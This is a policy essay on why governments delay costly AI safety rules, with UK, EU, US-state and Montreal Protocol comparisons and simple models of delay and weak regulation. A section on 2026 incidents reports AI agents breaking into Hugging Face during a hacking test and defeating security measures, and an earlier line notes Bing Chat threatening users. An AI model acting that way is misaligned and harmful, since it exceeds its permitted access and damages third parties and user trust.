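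Inspectors can estimate a ship's emissions from its fuel records. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A compute limit shares this problem with rules on autonomous weapons, because the same drone may attack under human control or choose its own targets, depending on its software. A revenue-based fee would be easier to check because companies already keep accounts of their sales.

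We also can't estimate from these negotiations how often governments fail to agree on costly rules, because the negotiations are all known for their delays. Governments did agree, for example, on the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

AI advances so quickly that even a successfully negotiated limit could be outdated by the time it takes effect. The IMO must give members six months' notice before adopting major changes, and the framework would take effect 16 months after adoption. If an AI agreement took the same 22 months and the computing used for the largest models quadrupled every year, those models would use about 13 times as much computing when the limit took effect as when governments first saw the final text.

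## Testing the explanation: single-party delay and rival causes

Talks among many governments are slow, but some governments that can act alone have also failed to adopt costly AI rules. If the need for agreement causes delay, a costly rule should take longer when several parties must consent than when one party can decide. It should also take longer than a cheap rule in the same multi-party body.

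The test must compare both cheap rules with costly ones and single parties with coalitions. Suppose a cheap rule takes 6 months under a single party and 9 in a coalition, while a costly rule takes 12 and 30. Cost then adds 6 months under the single party and 21 in the coalition, and the explanation has to account for the 15-month difference. If cost added 21 months under both, costly rules would be slow for reasons unrelated to the number of parties.

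### The United Kingdom's missing bill

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them, so the new government needed no other party's consent. In that month's King's Speech, which lists a British government's planned bills, the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing models legally binding.

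Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that ministers were supposed to have a draft by the end of 2024 and then talked of a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither had appeared by spring 2026. The article's author sits in the House of Lords and has his own AI bill, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check that the documents are missing. AI Central reported that in January 2026 the technology department asked 19 existing regulators to publish plans for handling AI in their own fields. The King's Speech that May listed 37 bills, none about AI.

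Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that humans could not control, because the country lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

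Without a law, testing before release depends on developers and the US government. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before its release, according to Mondaq. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that AISI had resumed such tests by 12 October.

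Narayan promised that day to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his plans created no new regulatory power, set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

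The commentator Elle Smith (2026) interprets it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argues that ministers could inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and require tests of their models if, for example, a British energy company relied on them. If she is right, Britain may end up regulating some frontier developers through a bill about something else.

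On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI rules, including no legal power to examine models and no mandatory incident reports. The committee, whose members come from three parties, wants an AI safety bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech before late 2027, more than three years after the original promise.

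Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, and includes a promise to pass the cyber bill, but it doesn't mention a bill on frontier AI.

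A government can therefore delay a costly AI rule for years even when no coalition partner or second chamber is blocking it. We can't tell whether a coalition would have taken even longer. The British case fits the prediction about cost better, because during the same period Parliament passed laws covering AI-generated deepfakes and automated decisions, which probably cost frontier developers much less than a regulator that could stop a release would.

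Counting ministries or the United States as parties could save the explanation only by making it fit any delay anywhere, since every government has ministries with different interests. A party governing alone may instead be cautious because it can't share the blame, as Pierson and Weaver argued about pensions. But pension cuts were unpopular, whereas 89% of people in an Ada Lovelace Institute poll wanted an independent AI regulator.

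### China and five other comparisons

The Chinese Communist Party doesn't need any rival's consent either. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final rules in July. By then China also had rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and sound.

A general AI law has made much less progress. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Scholars wrote a model law, but it was still only a proposal in February 2025, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). One-party rule let a regulator act quickly on subjects the leadership cared about, such as what chatbots may say, but it didn't produce a general law, which would have affected many more ministries and industries.

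Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions for 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models and protecting whistleblowers. The table shows how many each jurisdiction had in place in February 2025, excluding proposals.

| Jurisdiction | In full | In part | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | National governments by qualified majority, and the European Parliament |
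| China | 3 | 6 | One party |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | A legislature and a presidency under rival parties |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | One party with a large majority |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | A minority government and at least one other party |
| United States | 1 | 0 | Two chambers and the president |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | A president and a legislature of many parties |

The jurisdiction with the most parties had the most measures, the opposite of what the simple version of the explanation predicts. But the count gives a minor documentation duty the same weight as an independent risk assessment. The British government had also been in office for only seven months, while the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. In the EU, the Commission was responsible for making the first proposal.

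### Lobbying and the fear of falling behind

Lobbying can delay a rule whoever governs. It may even be easier under a single party, because a company has fewer people to persuade.

Casper and colleagues describe one way companies can influence the debate. In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article arguing that any "highly committal" AI policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it. Five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

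These ties gave the researchers an interest in weaker rules, but they don't show that the argument was insincere or that it changed any law. To test whether lobbying stopped the British bill, one would have to compare ministers' meetings with changes between drafts, but the government hasn't published any.

Governments may also fear that strict rules would put their country at a disadvantage. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, as Smith points out. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the United States. The figure was 11% for the EU, which has a binding AI law. Britain has no such law, yet the difference is only four percentage points, and data protection and competition law may explain some of it.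 But ministers who fear a disadvantage may hold back a rule even if the fear is exaggerated.

The United States has already shown that it can cut off access to models, which gives Britain a further reason for caution. Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement fits this concern, because common rules would put Britain at less of a disadvantage than national rules would. But President Trump has rejected international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), so a government that waits for his agreement may wait a long time.

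### Methods that aren't ready

Some AI rules are hard to write because nobody knows how to measure what they are meant to control. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so an auditor may approve a version that customers no longer use. Ball proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models instead of each individual model.

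Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, but argue that thresholds based on them may still be the only practical choice until governments can evaluate models well. If a threshold only decides who must register, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on releasing models above the threshold would need a much better measure.

Unready methods help explain the EU's late standards but only part of the British delay. The British committee found that Britain had no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. Fixing either problem would not require a new way to measure a model's abilities.

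### When waiting makes sense

It can make sense to postpone a rule even when it is worth adopting. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can't recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait until it knows more about demand. Developers can't recover what they spend on complying with a safety rule either, so they may also do better to wait.

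Suppose an audit system costs 100 to set up. There is a 50% chance that the danger is serious and audits would prevent harm worth 260. Otherwise they would prevent nothing. Adopting the system now has an expected gain of 30 (0.5 × 260 − 100). Suppose also that a year of research would reveal whether the danger is serious, but that a year without audits would allow harm worth 40 if it is. A government that waits would set up audits only if the danger is serious, so its expected gain is 60 (0.5 × (260 − 100 − 40)). Waiting is therefore better, even though adopting the system now also has a positive expected gain.

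If a government that learns nothing during the wait adopts the rule anyway, waiting is better when

λ × (1 − p) × K > p × D.

K is the cost of the rule, p is the chance that the danger is serious, D is the harm that the rule would have prevented during the wait, and λ is the chance that waiting reveals whether the danger is serious. In the example λ is 1, so the left side is 50 and the right side is 20. If D were 120, because a catastrophe could happen during the wait, the right side would be 60 and the government should act now. The same is true if D is unchanged but λ is only 30%, because the left side would then be 15, which is less than 20.

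The argument favours delay only if a mistaken rule is harder to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to building on wild land. Such building is hard to undo, so uncertainty is a reason to protect the land.

Multi-party bodies have a better reason to wait than single-party governments, because their vetoes also make a mistaken rule harder to repeal. A British government with a large majority could repeal its own law quickly, although companies would not recover what they had spent on compliance.

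### The reply to demands for more evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting may reveal very little, because companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

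They therefore distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. For food, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. In the formula above, process rules raise λ.

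Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They put both quotations next to a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others criticised California's SB 1047 for its focus on hypothetical risks.

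The statements are very similar, but people can use the same argument for different reasons. Tobacco companies' own research showed that smoking was harmful, whereas nobody has equivalent evidence about AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against grouping together everyone who asks for evidence.

Process rules can also be expensive. The 15 measures include risk assessments by independent third parties, which take staff time and could delay a launch. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers had already publicly committed to risk assessments. But a law would stop developers from dropping an assessment when a competitor is about to release a model.

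The incidents of 2026 provided some of the evidence that sceptics had asked for. Anyone who had honestly been waiting for it should then have changed position or explained what was still missing. Burnham changed position after a warning letter from AISI and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, the Financial Times wrote, but by early December he had pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. His shift fits honest waiting, but a prime minister who mainly cared about headlines might have done the same.

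### Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball thinks frontier AI needs governing but opposes giving the task to a central government regulator. One of his reasons is the familiar concern that regulators come to rely on the expertise of the companies they supervise, and the rules begin to reflect those companies' interests. He worries more about pressure from outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and the media, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on it. They might, for example, want a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

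He also doubts that governments would pay for a regulator or give it modern technology. The US office that enforces export controls on AI chips has too little money and outdated computer systems, even though both parties often support its work. Ball would instead let the government license several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

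If Ball is right, a legislature that fails to create a central regulator may have avoided a mistake. His argument about money is weaker in Britain, where AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and he acknowledges that both institutes hired able staff. His own plan would also need a new law to grant the protection from lawsuits, so it would face the same committees and vetoes. But developers would benefit from that law, which might make it easier to pass.

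### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts something different about which rules are delayed and when the delay ends.

| Main cause of delay | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Several parties must consent | Cost slows rules much more in coalitions and divided legislatures than under a single-party majority |
| Lobbying | Rules move faster once the companies that would pay change sides, whoever governs |
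| Fear of falling behind | The delay ends when competing countries adopt similar duties |
| Unready methods | Duties that need no new measurements pass quickly, and the others follow once the methods exist |
| Reasonable waiting | Governments pay for research, state what evidence would change their minds, and act when it appears |

Britain fits the last description only partly. It pays for research, but the committee found that the government hasn't defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so nobody can tell how much evidence would be enough. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images didn't have to wait for detailed standards, which fits the prediction about methods. But few companies opposed the ban, so it also fits the prediction about lobbying.

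No statistical study appears to have measured how quickly governments adopt AI laws. Such a study would have to include promised laws that were never adopted, since a list of adopted laws would leave out the British bill and make governments look faster than they are. Researchers would also need to estimate each rule's cost before knowing how long it took to adopt.

There are still too few national AI laws to test this, so American states may offer the best data. They have considered many AI bills, and one party controls both chambers and the governor's office in some states but not in others. But party control is a rough measure of who must agree. Democrats had full control in California, New York and Colorado, yet each state delayed or weakened a major AI bill.

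## What has shortened the delay

Some remedies for delay can change what the parties gain or lose by agreeing, regardless of who governs. The best evidence that such remedies can work comes from a 1987 treaty under which governments made companies give up a profitable group of chemicals.

### Compensation and phasing: the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later, and it took effect in January 1989.

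The Montreal Protocol kept the early costs low by phasing in its limits. Richer countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Poorer countries had ten years longer. In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. Phasing helps when the costs of a rule come long before its benefits, because companies can replace old equipment gradually.

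Countries still disagreed over who should pay. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they would have had to buy more expensive substitutes from Western companies. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The fund has since cost richer countries more than $4 billion.

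The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. Leaving aside the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, a country does better by joining if

F + T > C,

where C is its cost of switching, F is what the fund pays and T is the trade it would lose by staying out. If C is $50 million, F is $40 million and T is $15 million, the country joins, although neither the fund nor the trade restrictions would have been enough alone.

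Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, an easier case than AI. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had acted alone, so it had little reason to wait for others. A developer that accepts a limit on training has no comparable product to sell instead, and nobody can estimate the benefits of AI safety rules with similar confidence.

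California found a way to compensate developers that costs taxpayers very little. Its Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, lets developers choose whether to have an outside audit. If someone later sues over harm from an audited model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Developers may therefore gain some legal protection by paying for an audit, but this could make it harder for people harmed by AI to win in court.

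### Changing the default

A fixed start date helps against vetoes and blame avoidance, but legislators can usually move it, as they did in the EU and Colorado. Illinois legislators moved the start date of their rules for frontier developers from 2027 to 2028 in May 2026, before passing them, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

Legislators can make a deadline harder to postpone by specifying in advance what companies must do if technical standards are late. Companies would then have a weaker argument for delay, although someone with the right expertise would still have to write the interim rules.

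An expiry clause can reassure a party that fears it won't be able to repeal a rule later. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic "assault weapons", at a direct cost to gun makers, but only for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote for repeal. A temporary limit on training AI models could lapse in the same way.

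Supporters can also attach a costly rule to a bill that legislators are reluctant to reject. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. These restrictions could be expensive for companies such as ASML, which makes the equipment and expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

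But this approach doesn't remove every veto. Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had to approve the three bills first, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, had got a similar measure removed. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

Defence bills can also stall. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that an attempt to begin Senate debate on that year's bill failed on 14 July 2026, with 50 votes for and 46 against. The attempt needed 60 votes. Attaching a rule to such a bill also makes it harder to hold individual legislators responsible for that rule.

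### Letting an agency change the threshold

Letting an agency update a compute threshold can keep it from falling far behind better training methods. Suppose the law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the computation needed to build a dangerous model, and that this amount halves every year. If changing the threshold requires a new statute that takes three years, the computation needed will by then have fallen to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the threshold. If an agency can change it in nine months, the computation needed will have fallen only to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

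The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A few large countries can block an ordinary law in the Council by denying its supporters a qualified majority, but the Council can object to a delegated act only if opponents assemble that majority themselves.

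The Montreal Protocol similarly lets a two-thirds majority of members, if it meets certain further conditions, tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. The members used this procedure in 1990 to replace a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

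The main objection is that the threshold determines which companies have to pay, and voters can't remove the officials who set it. Legislators may prefer this arrangement because they can avoid blame for the result. They can keep some control by giving the agency a permitted range, requiring it to explain each change publicly, and reserving a right to object. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature must vote on them.

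Delegation also gives more power to whoever controls the agency. A president who opposes AI rules could appoint someone who raises the threshold until hardly any company is above it. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since it lets the agency raise thresholds but not lower them. Companies can also challenge an agency in court, as Meta and TikTok did over the EU's supervision fees.

Delegating a decision can also delay it. California's SB 813 leaves the state's Government Operations Agency to decide what makes an auditor competent. Legislators passed the bill without having that difficult technical argument, but developers can't hire a state-approved auditor until the agency has set the criteria.

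### The 2026 incidents as a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

A crisis could speed up rules by making delay more harmful, as Alesina and colleagues found with large budget deficits. But a law adopted after the attack is evidence for this only if the attack changed its content or timing. The table shows the main American responses by early December.

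| Measure | Date | Under way before the attack? | New duty for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July | Complete | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| AI incident reporting in the Defense Department | House passed it 22 July; not yet law | Yes, in the bill since May | None; covers the department's own systems |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September | Yes, introduced in 2025 | None; rules for auditors |
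| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Signed 18 September | No | None; earlier deadlines for a state agency |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | No | None; voluntary |
| Chip export restrictions | Cleared for the defence bill by 3 December; not yet law | Yes | None; would bind makers of chips and equipment |

The strictest of these laws is Illinois's SB 315, but Governor JB Pritzker signed it five days before the attack began. It requires outside audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of its duties, including the audits, begin on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, although The Paypers gave the start of 2027. Only the annual disclosure statements and a ban on false statements begin in 2027.

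Earlier incidents may have helped the Illinois bill. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned an attack on a water utility in which the attackers used AI. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

California's two bills were further from completion in July, so the attack could have affected them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, while SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills, and OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, mentioned new evidence about the danger from AI agents, but he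 also said the law carried out a recommendation by the governor's expert panel, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The panel reported in June 2025, more than a year before the attack.

There is better evidence that the incidents influenced Newsom's executive order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that had defeated security measures and hacked other companies. It brings the deadline for the auditor registry forward by 13 months, from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027, and sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that state-approved auditors must meet. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stricter measures, such as placing outside auditors inside AI laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order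 doesn't impose these measures on developers.

Newsom signed more AI laws on 30 September. One makes gene synthesis companies check their customers and the material they ship, which could add to their costs. Others concern automated dismissals, health care and deepfakes, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). His summary mentions no new duties for frontier developers.

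Congress had passed no AI safety law by 4 December. The Defense Department's incident reporting programme was already in the text that the House Armed Services Committee released on 26 May, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but they had taken much of it from a draft published in June. Some of the support for the chip restrictions came from the Nvidia scandal, so the attack was at most part of the reason they progressed.

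House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues say it has more than two dozen members and would help Congress respond quickly to incidents. According to National Law Review, Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Companies can legally refuse such a request.

The quickest responses therefore came from Newsom and President Trump, who could act without a legislature, and neither response imposed a costly duty on developers. But five months is a short test. Most state legislatures had finished their yearly sessions by July, and Congress was approaching an election. The attack mainly harmed a technology company, so few voters suffered directly. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a better test.

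The attack may also have weakened some companies' resistance. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements. But it had already supported the Illinois audits in the spring, so the attack can't fully explain its position.

Legislators can prepare bills to pass after an accident. Newsom could speed up California's auditing system within days because the legislature had just created it. But nobody can responsibly use a crisis as a method for passing laws, because people must suffer harm first.

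### Passing a cheaper rule first

Companies have less reason to oppose a cheaper rule. California's SB 53, for example, became law after the costlier SB 1047 had failed. Passing a cheaper rule can also reduce the cost of the next one. Suppose California's law requires a developer to spend $3 million on a safety framework. If Illinois then requires the same framework and a $1 million audit, its law adds only $1 million to the developer's costs.

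This may have helped Illinois, which modelled its law on those of California and New York and then added the audits. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. But TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators postponed the main duties and barred private citizens from suing under the law.

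A cheap first rule can be harmful if it makes companies less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this risk with a model of two companies. A general developer builds an AI system with safety level g. A specialist then adapts it for one use, such as medical screening, and can raise the safety level to s. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, and each pays for the safety it adds. In a simple version with an equal split of revenue, their profits are

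developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can add nothing, even though this floor is below the current level, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Each company then earns 0.245. The specialist stays because it spends only about 0.240 on safety, and the developer is better off than before because it spends nothing. The table gives the results for several floors.

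| Legal minimum | Safety added by the developer | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

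In this example, a minimum safety level that applies only to the specialist reduces safety when it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue if it added no safety itself. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety but lets the developer leave most of the safety work to the specialist. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety doubles and both earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

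The researchers prove that whenever the two companies share revenue and costs rise as in this example, at least one level of safety floor on the specialist will backfire. They also ran almost 50,000 simulations of a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak floors on the specialist could backfire.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for the worst AI risks. In the model, customers pay more for a safer product. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce that investment. The model also has companies always complying and specialists never making a system less safe. In practice, adapting an AI system can remove some of its safeguards.

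The laws in California, New York and Illinois put their duties on frontier developers, so a developer can't respond by leaving the work to a specialist. That is more likely when legislators make a rule less costly by exempting the original developer and regulating only the companies that use its models. Colorado's legislators faced the choice of whether to do this in August 2025, during failed talks over developers' liability.
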